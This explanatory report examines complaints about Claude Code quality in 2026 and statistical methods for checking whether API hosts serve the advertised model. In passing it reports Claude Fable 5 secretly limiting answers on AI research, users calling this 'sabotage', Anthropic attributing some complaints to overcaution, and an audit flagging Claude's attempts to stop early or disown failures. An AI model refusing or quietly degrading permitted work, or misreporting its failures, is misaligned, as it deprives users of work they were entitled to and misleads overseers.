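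**Reduced effort.** At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence with significantly less latency" on most tasks. It also made customers' usage allowances last longer. The company made medium the default and told users in a dialog box. People soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting easier to see and change, but most users stayed on medium. After more complaints, Anthropic changed the default back to high and set an even higher default for Opus 4.7.

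**Lost context.** At each of an agent's many short turns, Claude Code sends the model the conversation so far. This normally includes the model's earlier reasoning, which records why it made each edit. Anthropic caches the conversation to avoid processing the same text every turn, but the cache expires when a session sits idle, and the servers must then process everything again when the session resumes. To reduce that work, Anthropic decided to delete the old reasoning once, on resuming a session that had been idle for more than an hour.

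Because of a bug, Claude Code continued to delete Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, leaving only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was working on a job, even the reasoning for that job was deleted. Claude still had a record of what it had done but less and less of why, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. The constant deletions also made the cached copies useless, and Anthropic thinks this is why some customers used up their allowances unusually fast.

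The bug got through human and automated reviews, as well as several kinds of automated test. Two unrelated experiments then made it hard for Anthropic's staff to reproduce. One of them hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic later ran its own review tool on the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the related code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

Opus 4.7 tends to write a lot, so when Anthropic released it on 16 April, the company added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no decline. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of tests. On one test, which Anthropic didn't name, the brevity instruction had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by about 3%. That is a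 modest effect on one test out of many, and the earlier tests could easily have missed it.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that a Reddit user still found instructions to be brief in the prompt after 20 April and wrote a script to counteract them. InfoQ treats the user's better results as confirmation of Anthropic's diagnosis, but one person's impression of a homemade fix is weak evidence. InfoQ also mentions a complaint, missing from Anthropic's account, that Claude Code sends some tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than users expect and shows this only in its detailed logs.

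The complaints were again inconsistent because the faults affected different users at different times. On 2 April, a user who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have had no trouble. A user on the default setting got less reasoning, and one who also returned to a session after a long break then lost most of that reasoning. None of the three faults was active from 10 to 16 April. Then a different one appeared on the same day as a new model, which people might naturally have blamed. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the complaints had been "grounded in real problems", though not in the models themselves.

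### The audit of 6,852 sessions

The best-known complaint was a long post on Claude Code's GitHub page. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified the poster as Stella Laurenzo, who concluded that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. According to Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), Ben Vanik analyzed the data. Vanik's copy of the report, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026), says that Claude wrote the text from Vanik's data.

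The audit covers 6,852 session files from 30 January to 1 April 2026, with 234,760 tool calls (actions such as reading or editing a file) and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. These are some of its main counts:

| | 30 January to 12 February | 13 February to 7 March | 8 to 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file Claude had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
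| Visible changes of mind per 1,000 tool calls | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| Interruptions by the user per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The audit concludes that Claude had moved from studying code before changing it to editing first, and attributes this to a cut in how much it reasoned. It also links the decline to a change that hid the reasoning from users. That change reached half of all reasoning blocks on 8 March, the day someone else reported a fall in quality.

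Anthropic's postmortem supports part of this. Reduced reasoning was a cause from 4 March, which fits well with the steep rise in interruptions after that date. The deletion bug would have added forgetfulness in the audit's last week. The brevity instruction came two weeks too late to have contributed.

But much of the decline happened too early for any of the three changes to have caused it. In the audit's weekly figures, the number of files read per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February. By its estimate, the typical reasoning block shrank from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February, and then only to about 600 after the effort cut.

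Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, offered a different explanation for the February drop. Claude Code had switched to adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to reason, on 9 February, when Opus 4.6 launched. The audit's baseline for reasoning length ends on 8 February, so much of its "before" period may describe an older model or an older way of allotting reasoning. The result could be just as bad for customers, but the cause would be an upgrade with drawbacks rather than an unchanged model getting worse.

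Cherny also said that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, and suggested that its absence from the saved files had misled the analysis. This addresses the link to 8 March but not the estimated lengths. Every reasoning block carries a coded signature even when its text is hidden, and the audit used the signature's length to estimate the text's length. The two lengths correlated at 0.97 in the 7,146 blocks where both were available. It is unknown whether the correlation still held after the text was hidden.

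In another reply, Cherny described a user's sessions, all run at high effort. Claude had not reasoned at all in the turns where it invented facts, such as a version number or a list of software packages, while its answers were correct in the turns with deep reasoning. Cherny suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns and suggested turning it off for the time being. One user reported a huge improvement after doing this, but another kept getting bad results. The April postmortem doesn't list adaptive thinking among its causes, so it may not fully explain the worse output people noticed that spring.

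Some of the audit's other numbers are much weaker evidence. A script that flagged phrases Claude used when trying to stop early or disown a failure fired 173 times after 8 March and never before that date. But its author added each phrase after seeing Claude use it, so the script was built to find the later behaviour. The workload also grew. One to three sessions ran at a time in February, and five to ten or more ran at a time across ten projects in March, which left less attention for each.

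Missing records almost certainly explain the most dramatic comparison, an 80-fold rise in requests between February and March for about the same number of prompts. The February data contains only 1,498 requests for 5,608 prompts, although a prompt normally needs at least one request. The audit warns that its January logs are incomplete but treats the February total as sound.

Many users also believed that Claude got worse during busy hours. In the audit's data from after 8 March, reasoning was slightly longer during the American working day than outside it, the opposite of what this theory predicts. The audit still suggested that Anthropic was rationing reasoning according to load, based on differences between single hours, one of which had only 13 reasoning blocks.

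### Six tasks against thirty

On the weekend before 13 April, as complaints about Claude Code continued, a company called BridgeMind said in a widely shared post on X that it had proof of a decline. It said Opus 4.6 had fallen from second place to tenth on its test for made-up answers, scoring 68.3% compared with 83.3% a week earlier.

Okoth (2026) reports in *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’* that the computer scientist Paul Calcraft noticed that the first score came from 6 tasks and the second from 30. On the 6 tasks included in both runs, Calcraft put the scores at 87.6% and 85.4%, and a single invented answer accounted for most of the difference. If all tasks count equally, Opus 4.6 averaged about 64% on the 24 new ones. It dropped down the table mainly because BridgeMind had given it harder tasks.

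This doesn't show that Opus 4.6 was working normally, because running six tasks once each couldn't have detected a decline of several points. The claimed measurement was wrong, but many complaints about the same model at the time were justified. Neither the popularity of a complaint nor the failure of one test was strong evidence of whether the model's output had gotten worse.

### "We never intentionally degrade our models"

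Anthropic has denied deliberate degradation in slightly different words each time. In early September 2025, it said in a notice quoted by Willison (2025) that it never intentionally degrades quality "as a result of demand or other factors". In its postmortem a week later, it said that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load. In April 2026, it wrote, "We never intentionally degrade our models".

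The effort cut was intentional, though, and Anthropic's own tests had indicated that answers would be slightly worse. The April statement is true if "our models" means the weights, or the models as API customers receive them. It is hard to reconcile with the experience of someone who paid for Claude Code and used the default settings. Anthropic conceded that the change had a downside when it called it "the wrong tradeoff".

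The company had announced the change in a dialog box in the product, and anyone could reverse it with one command. Cherny wrote that medium effort was a "sweet spot" for most users. A sensible person could have made the same choice, because waiting several minutes for a simple edit is also a kind of poor quality. But the dialog box was easy to dismiss. One programmer replied to Cherny that they had learned of the new default only after the output "nosedived" and they had lost about a day's work.

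Critics suspected that Anthropic's real motive was to save money. Less reasoning uses less computing power, which was scarce. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that Anthropic's API had recently been available only 98.95% of the time, and that the spot price of renting GPUs had risen 48%. This gives the company a motive but doesn't show that it acted on it. Anthropic restored high effort after five weeks, while the shortage continued, which is weak evidence against the theory.

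The slow response probably damaged trust as much as the faults did. Fortune (2026) reported that some users had cancelled their subscriptions and others felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's replies. An executive at a software consultancy told LeadDev that the explanation came roughly seven weeks after the first change. Anthropic reset every subscriber's usage limits and promised that more of its staff would use the public version of Claude Code. It also said it would test every system prompt change on each model and release risky changes gradually.

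### Fable 5 and Fable 5.2

In June 2026, less than two months after the April statement, Anthropic released the system card for Claude Fable 5, which said the company would deliberately limit how well the model answered requests that seemed to be aimed at developing a leading language model. Fortune (2026) reported that the limits would be "not visible to the user" and that Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that the passage was on page 13 and that critics worried the secrecy would hamper academic research. For requests about cybersecurity or biology, by contrast, Fable 5 openly passed the user to a weaker model.

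Anthropic had disclosed the policy, but a user who got a poor answer could not tell whether the policy was the reason. The company backed down within days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthropic promised to make the limits visible, apologised, and again called its choice "the wrong tradeoff".

Even the open restrictions caused trouble for testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that when a safety filter flagged a prompt to Fable 5 in Claude Code, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Testers who didn't search the logs could publish a score for Fable 5 that included answers from Opus 4.8.

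The June reversal made people more likely to suspect Anthropic. In November 2026 the engineer Pietro Schirano wrote on X that Claude models would "sabotage" machine-learning research at every stage. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) quotes a reply from Anthropic spokesperson Edwin Wee Arbus, who said the company does not degrade answers about AI research "at serving time". It had, however, limited some of Claude Fable 5.2's AI research skills during training. His example was work on kernels, the low-level programs that run calculations on chips such as GPUs. *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Anthropic attributed some of the other complaints to overcaution in the model.

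If that account is right, Fable 5.2's limit is in its weights, unlike the faults in the earlier Claude cases. Anthropic fixed the faults of 2025 and early 2026 by changing software, and the same models then worked as before. A better prompt or a higher effort setting may not restore a skill that a company held back in training, so a developer who needs that skill may have to use another model. Schirano had already done that, with an add-on that sent Claude's work to other models.

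## Open-weight models sold under one name by many hosts

Anthropic could trace its faults because it had Claude's weights and the servers that ran them. Its customers had neither, so they could only compare new answers with old ones. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot AI's Kimi are open-weight models, which means the developer publishes the weights and anyone with suitable machines can download and run them. Someone who doubts a company's version of Llama can compare its answers with those from the published weights, even if they saved no old answers.

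Most users pay a hosting company because running a model themselves is expensive even when the weights are open, as *Ventor-QTest* (2026) points out. Popular models have many hosts. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) counted 29 hosts in late 2025 on AI Ping, a service that passes requests on to different hosts, and 23 of them sold DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices tended to stay near the developer's, while speed, the length of text accepted and error handling varied much more. Li and colleagues work for AI Ping, which has a commercial interest in such differences. They don't claim that every host runs exactly the weights its model name implies.

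### Why two hosts can give different answers

A host may quantize a model so that it runs on fewer or cheaper machines. It may also send some requests to a smaller or older model to raise its profit or because the requested model is overloaded, as Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) note in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* Some hosts use a different temperature or add a system prompt or a watermark, a statistical pattern that makes the text recognisable later.

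Other differences are mistakes. Before a chat model receives a conversation, a piece of software called a chat template joins the messages into one text, with markers that show who wrote each part and where the model's reply should begin. If the host's software leaves out a marker, the model gets the wrong input even though its weights are correct.

Selling a cheap model under the name of an expensive one is dishonest. The other differences may be choices the host thinks harmless, or faults it doesn't know about. All of these can look the same to outsiders.

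Even at temperature 0, a host's answers can differ from those of one's own copy of the same model, because differences in hardware and software are enough to change the output. When Cai and colleagues compared answers word for word on 100 questions with two models, the outputs never matched exactly at any host. Benchmarks often miss real changes. In the same study, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU at full precision and 77.8% in an 8-bit version. Asking a model what it is doesn't help much either, since the answers gave at best the model family and not reliably its size or precision.

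### Measuring the distance between two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used statistical tests to check whether a host's answers could have come from the same source as answers from the reference weights. In their main test, the model continues 25 short Wikipedia passages in five languages. The tester collects about ten continuations of each passage from the host and ten from the reference weights, at a temperature of 1 and with at most 50 tokens each.

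The tester then compares pairs of answers to the same prompt. The similarity *k* of two answers is the number of positions at which they have the same token. The distance between the two sets is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here *x* and *x′* are two answers from the reference weights, *y* and *y′* are two answers from the host, and 𝔼 is the average over such pairs. If both sets come from the same model, a host answer resembles a reference answer, on average, as much as two reference answers resemble each other, so the terms cancel.

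Suppose a prompt asks for an animal in three words. The reference weights give "a red fox" and "a red hen", and the host gives "a grey fox" and "a grey hen". The two reference answers have the same word in two positions, and so do the host's two answers. The four pairs of one reference answer and one host answer agree in 2, 1, 1 and 2 positions, an average of 1.5. The distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 1.

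To find out whether a distance of 1 is large, the tester can pool the four answers, split them into two new pairs and measure again. If the host runs the right model, the distance for the real split should be typical of all the possible splits. Four answers can form two pairs in only three ways. Putting the foxes together and the hens together also gives 1, and the remaining split gives −2. (The true distance can't be negative, but an estimate from so few answers can.) Two of the three splits, including the real one, give a distance of at least 1, so these answers are no evidence against the host.

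With hundreds of answers there are many more ways to split them, and the test reports a difference if, say, fewer than 5% of random splits give a distance as large as the real one. That 5% is the false-alarm rate, or how often the test reports a change when there is none. A test's power is how often it detects a real change. When Gao and colleagues quantized or watermarked models themselves, their test's median power was 77.4%. It also had a better than even chance of detecting that they had fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples, even when the examples were computer code and the test used Wikipedia.

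In the summer of 2024 they applied the test to 31 endpoints at nine companies, covering four Llama models. They lowered the false-alarm rate to 1% and repeated each test ten times. An endpoint failed only if at least half of the runs found a difference. To fail, it also had to differ from the weights at both 32-bit and 16-bit precision, since they considered either acceptable. For the two smaller models they also tested coding problems and general requests.

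| Host | Endpoints tested | Endpoints that differed |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon Bedrock | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Fireworks AI | 4 | 1 |
| Azure AI Studio | 4 | 0 |
| Deepinfra | 4 | 0 |
| Together.ai | 4 | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says the team did not tell any of the hosts about the work before publishing it.

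Eleven of 31 is a high share, but it doesn't mean that eleven hosts had swapped the model. Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The paper prints three of Perplexity's continuations of a text about a book of interviews, and all three name the same publisher and year, while the reference answers vary much more. A host running the right weights would produce this pattern if it used a lower temperature than the researchers requested.

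The test also can't show whether a host's answers are worse. On the coding problems, Gao and colleagues found that the distance between two versions was only moderately linked to the difference in their accuracy. Some pairs were far apart because they failed in different ways.

A pass is also fairly weak evidence. Cai and colleagues found the same test much less effective. It detected the 8-bit version of the smaller model they tried less than 20% of the time. For the larger model, it did no better than chance when only a fifth of the answers came from the 8-bit version.

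### One ordinary question at a time

A dishonest host could recognize ten requests to continue the same Wikipedia excerpt as a test and treat them differently. To avoid this, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt to the host only once and takes its prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. A run needs 100 requests to the host. The tester also uses the reference weights on their own machine to generate 100 answers to each prompt.

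The tester scores each answer by how unexpected its wording is. At every position, the reference model ranks all possible tokens from the likeliest down, and the score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer. An answer made up entirely of first choices scores 0. The tester then finds where the host's answer falls among the 100 reference answers:

$$r = \frac{(\text{number of lower scores}) + U \times (\text{number of equal scores})}{100}$$

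where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the host's answer scores higher than 97 of the others and ties with none, *r* is 0.97. For one prompt this means little. Over 100 prompts, though, the values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about ten in each tenth of the range. If thirty of them lie above 0.9, the host is almost certainly not running the reference model in the same way.

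Zhu and colleagues compared this with the MMD test, allowing 100 requests for each. They varied the share of answers that came from a quantized version, from 0% to 100%, and averaged each test's statistical power over that range.

| Quantized version | Rank test | MMD test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
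| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The rank test is somewhat better than the other test at detecting 4-bit versions, and neither is much use for detecting 8-bit ones. Missing an 8-bit version matters less, because customers are also least likely to notice it. In Cai and colleagues' benchmarks, most of the 8-bit models scored about as well as the originals, though Llama 3 8B fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on MATH.

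The two tests gave mostly the same results on live services. Both found clear differences at two hosts of Llama 3.2 3B. Their results differed for Mistral 7B at Hugging Face, where the MMD test found a difference in every run and the rank test in only 19%. The MMD result was so high because Hugging Face's service left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every later character by one position, so the characters no longer matched. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the MMD test found a difference in 21% of runs.

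### Allowing for honest differences

Many hosts apply repetition penalties, cut off unlikely tokens or add a default system prompt, usually without documenting it. A test that accepts only one exact set-up will flag many hosts that run the right weights. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tries to distinguish these choices from cases where a host sends a fraction of its requests to a cheaper model.

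They reasoned that a different setting shifts all the answers a little, while a substitute model produces individual answers that stand out. They give each answer a score:

$$z = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}$$

The surprise *s* of token *t* is minus the logarithm of the probability that the reference weights gave it. *H* and σ² are the mean and variance of the surprise the model would produce at that point. An answer with a *z* of 3 is three standard deviations more surprising than expected.

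The tester first adjusts the assumed temperature until the scores of the whole batch centre on zero, which removes most of the effect of the host's settings, and then counts the answers that still score above 3. To set a limit for this count, Mei and colleagues ran the genuine model under 16 to 19 plausible configurations and chose a number that would give about 5% false alarms or fewer under any of them. For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 out of 200. A host that diverted 10% of requests would return about 20 answers from the substitute model, and the test would flag it if at least eight answers in the batch scored above 3.

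They tried this on 26 endpoints that appeared to be honest, 17 for Qwen3.8-27B and 9 for Gemma-4-31B-it. The false-alarm rate was never above 0.069. For the power, they mixed real answers from other models into answers from the genuine one. These are the results for 10% substitution and 200 requests:

| Model advertised | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another host | 0.33 | 0.69 |
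| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer's platform | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The power was at least 0.69 in 13 of the 16 settings. All three failures involved Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. A host that kept serving the older version to some customers would be the hardest to detect, at least with this method. Doubling the number of requests helped with the short answers but not with the long ones from the developer's platform, where the power stayed at zero.

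When Mei and colleagues set the limits of the MMD test and the rank test by the same rule, both had a power of 0.00 against the main substitutes in the short-answer settings. Mei and colleagues had to adapt the older tests and were promoting a rival, so someone else ought to repeat the comparison. But there is good reason to expect a large loss of power, because a limit loose enough to pass every honest host also passes many dishonest ones, unless the test has some way to tell them apart.

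Calling the endpoints "honest" is partly an assumption. Mei and colleagues classified them from the hosts' own statements and a short check that they obeyed the temperature setting. If one of the 26 was secretly diverting requests, its pass was counted as a success when it should have been counted as a miss. The results also depend heavily on which configurations are treated as plausible. When the team left out the ones with repetition penalties, the test flagged the service run by Qwen's own developer in 27% of trials.

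### Tool choices as a signature

One host in that study openly added its own system prompt, and the test flagged that host in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with long ones. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem directly and proposed looking at which tool a model picks instead of what it writes.

Wang and colleagues give the model a simple request, like scheduling a team meeting for Thursday, and several tools that would do the job equally well. The tools have different names but identical descriptions, and their order changes at random. Models have stable preferences among such tools. If a model running the reference weights picks create_event 70% of the time and schedule_meeting 30%, and the host's model picks them 40% and 60% of the time, the distance for that request is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. This is the maximum mean discrepancy again, but with a simpler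 similarity rule that counts two choices as either the same or different. The full test repeats 20 requests 50 times each and costs less than a dollar.

The test based on tool choices told apart all 630 pairs of 36 open-weight models and never reported a difference between a model and itself. The MMD test, which compares text, had the same results. The rank test also told every pair apart but gave two false alarms. Tool choices are therefore no better than text at identifying a model under clean conditions.

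The advantage appears when the host adds instructions. Wang and colleagues changed only the hidden system prompt for five small models. The table shows how many of the five models each test wrongly reported as a different model.

| Hidden system prompt | MMD test | Rank test | Tool-choice test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| About 50 tokens of customer-service instructions | 4 | 5 | 1 |
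| Total, out of 15 | 10 (67%) | 8 (53%) | 1 (7%) |

Anyone relying on the text-based tests would have accused an honest host of substitution more often than not, in some cases because of a single space. This casts some doubt on the older results too, since a few of the eleven Llama endpoints may have differed only in this way.

The text-based tests still correctly detected that the answers had changed, which can matter to a customer even when the host runs the advertised weights.

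Hosts often reveal such additions by accident, because they report how many tokens each prompt contained and a tester who knows the official template can compare that number with their own count. Wang and colleagues tested nine live endpoints and found between one and 25 extra tokens at five of them. The MMD test indicated a difference at eight of the nine endpoints, the rank test at seven and the tool-choice test at two, but nobody outside the hosts knows which results were correct.

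The tool-choice test rejected a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B but passed a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B, so a pass doesn't guarantee full precision. The test also gave false alarms for two of six models with instructions like those agent software uses to tell a model how to call tools.

The same approach works for closed models if the official API is the reference. Nine OpenAI models sold through the reseller OpenRouter all matched OpenAI's own service. Less official resellers have done worse. In a survey cited by Wang and colleagues, 45.8% of 24 endpoints failed an identity check, and one product sold as GPT-5 seemed to be the much smaller GLM-4-9B.

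### Moonshot's comparison of Kimi hosts

A developer has reason to check the companies that host its models, because users may blame the model for a host's mistakes. In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), the Chinese company Moonshot AI wrote that "Kimi K2 performance is inconsistent across API vendors". The company had begun to publish each host's results by name.

Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host. It checks whether the host's model calls a tool on the same requests as the model on Moonshot's own service, and reports the match as an F1 score like the one for DROP. It also measures the share of calls that follow the required format. The table gives that share for some hosts on 15 November 2025. An asterisk marks an F1 score below the level Moonshot considered acceptable.

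| Host | Kimi K2 Thinking | Kimi K2 0905 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI | 100% | 100% |
| Fireworks | 100% | 100% |
| SiliconFlow | 99.0% | 99.8% |
| NovitaAI | 96.5%* | 100% |
| AtlasCloud | 95.7% | 72.4% |
| DeepInfra | 86.9% | 100% |
| Google Vertex | 85.8% | – |
| Together | 84.6% | 72.0% |
| Chutes | 83.1%* | 96.7% |
| Groq | – | 100%* |
| Nebius | – | 84.5%* |

A host can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. Every call from Groq was valid, but the model there often called a tool when Moonshot's didn't, or the reverse. At Nebius the model made only about half as many calls as at Moonshot. NovitaAI's asterisk means much less, because its F1 score was 72.2%, just below the 73% limit. Even on Moonshot's own service, the results of repeated tests matched only about 76% of the time on this measure, because the model's choices are partly random.

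DeepInfra had a perfect score for one model and a poor one for the other, and AtlasCloud showed the opposite pattern. That looks more like faults in particular set-ups than a policy of lowering quality to save money.

vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer's account, shows how such trouble arises. The engineer ran the published weights of Kimi K2 on vLLM, which is open-source software for running language models, and put them through Moonshot's test. This copy made 218 valid tool calls, while Moonshot's own service had made almost 1,300.

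The weights were fine, but vLLM had dropped a setting, so the prompt ended without the marker for the start of the model's reply, and the model continued the user's text instead. In other prompts, an empty message turned into a stray piece of code. vLLM also discarded some usable calls because their labels were in a slightly different format. After Moonshot corrected its template, the count rose to about 1,000.

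About 24% of the calls were still invalid, often because the model called a tool that the request hadn't offered. Moonshot's own service prevents this with extra software that blocks any token that would lead to a forbidden call. Part of the reliability that its customers saw therefore came from this software rather than from the published weights. Unmodified vLLM scored 76%, and SGLang, a similar program, scored 73%. Four hosts of K2 0905, including Together and AtlasCloud, scored between 72% and 73%, probably because they lacked the extra software. They may well have been running the right weights.

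Moonshot competes with the hosts it grades and uses its own service as the standard, so it has an interest in the outcome. But it published the code and half of the test data, and told hosts how to fix the problems.

In April 2026 Moonshot AI released a broader set of checks. According to its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, many of the odd benchmark scores that users had reported came from wrong sampling settings, so Moonshot's own API now enforces the right ones for the thinking mode. After ruling out wrong settings, the company still found widespread differences between hosts. The new checks include a long mathematics test because short benchmarks can miss damage from quantization. Moonshot also promised hosts early access to new models and planned a permanent public leaderboard.

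### Hosts that don't want to be checked

These tests work best when a host treats the tester like any other customer. A host that wanted to hide a substitution could try to recognise tests, substitute so rarely that a few hundred requests would not reveal it, or withhold log probabilities, which would otherwise be the most sensitive evidence. To avoid being recognised, testers can use ordinary questions, as Zhu and colleagues do, or write questions that no host has seen. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software test available in 2025 could reliably catch a host determined to cheat.

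Stronger checks need the host's help. *DiFR* (2025) notes that if the host and the tester use the same random seed for sampling, the tester can check individual token choices, whereas the MMD and rank tests check only whether the answers fit the right distribution. The host can also use a processor with a sealed area that can certify which program and weights it has loaded. When Cai and colleagues tested this on a small Llama model with 64 requests running at once, total output fell by about 3% and the first token took 16% longer to arrive. The slowdown is modest, but the host has to accept it, and the customer has to trust the chip's maker.

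People rent large models because they can't run them, so they also can't easily produce the reference answers. Most of the published trials used models small enough for one or two processors, while Moonshot's full set of checks took about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each. The developer's own API is a cheaper reference, and the only one available for closed models such as GPT-6 and Claude. But it can't reveal a change the developer makes, because the reference changes too.

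## How to check whether a replacement is worse

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not release the weights of GPT-6, Claude and Gemini, so outsiders can check whether a replacement is worse only by comparing its answers with the old model's.

Complaints about replacement models usually confuse whether anything has changed behind a model's name with whether a new model is worse for a particular use. These questions need different tests, because a detector sensitive enough to notice a change of processors doesn't measure whether the answers got worse, and a good quality test can miss a real change that doesn't affect the score.

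### How much an unchanged model disagrees with itself

Before comparing two versions, a tester needs to know how much a single version's answers vary between runs. In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave the March snapshot of GPT-3.5 the same survey of 1,506 opinion questions twice, and its answers differed 2.8% of the time. The June snapshot's answers differed 7.0% of the time. Between the two snapshots, 27% of the opinions changed, far more than chance would produce. Because the snapshots varied by different amounts, the test is worth repeating on both versions.

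Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the noise. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions and then repeated the same command. About 1.3% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Changing the serving software or the number or type of processors raised this to between 2.4% and 2.8%. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and tiny rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks, which may change the rest of the answer. The overall score moved by no more than 0.14 points, because the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

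### Log-probability tracking

The method that Chauvin and colleagues used on 189 endpoints detects only whether a model has changed. The tester sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. APIs that offer log probabilities return them for between 5 and 20 tokens. They are much more informative than the reply itself, because a model may reply with the same token before and after an update even though that token's probability has fallen from 62% to 58%.

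Because the numbers fluctuate, the tester compares averages. In the experiments, Chauvin's team took ten responses from each of the two versions and averaged the log probability of each token. If $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the two averages for token *i*, and *n* different tokens appeared, the distance is

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

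Suppose only two tokens appear, with averages of −0.5 and −1.2 in August and −0.7 and −1.0 in September. Each average moved by 0.2, so *S* is 0.2. The tester shuffles the twenty responses between the two months, as in the MMD test for open-weight hosts, to find out whether that is unusual. If a token is missing from one response's list, the tester fills in the lowest value on that list, since the token can't have been more likely than that.

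To measure sensitivity, the team made 58 altered versions of each of five open-weight models by fine-tuning them, deleting weights or adding random noise. The lightest fine-tuning was one step on one conversation. The table gives each method's AUC, the chance that an altered model gets a higher change score than an unaltered one (0.5 for guessing).

| Method | AUC | Cost of checking every hour for a year |
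|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
| MMD test | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices. The methods clearly differ in cost, but the confidence intervals for the top two AUCs overlap considerably. All three methods had difficulty detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses less compute and changes a model far less than full fine-tuning. The largest model in the trial had 8 billion parameters, so how well the methods detect changes in the largest commercial models is partly a guess.

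The main obstacle is access. Of the 710 endpoints on OpenRouter that answered a request, only 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. Providers can also add restrictions later. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, which made a one-token check impossible there. It did not add this requirement to its own API.

Asking the provider what caused an alarm may not help. When the team wrote to four companies about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

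### When the API returns only text

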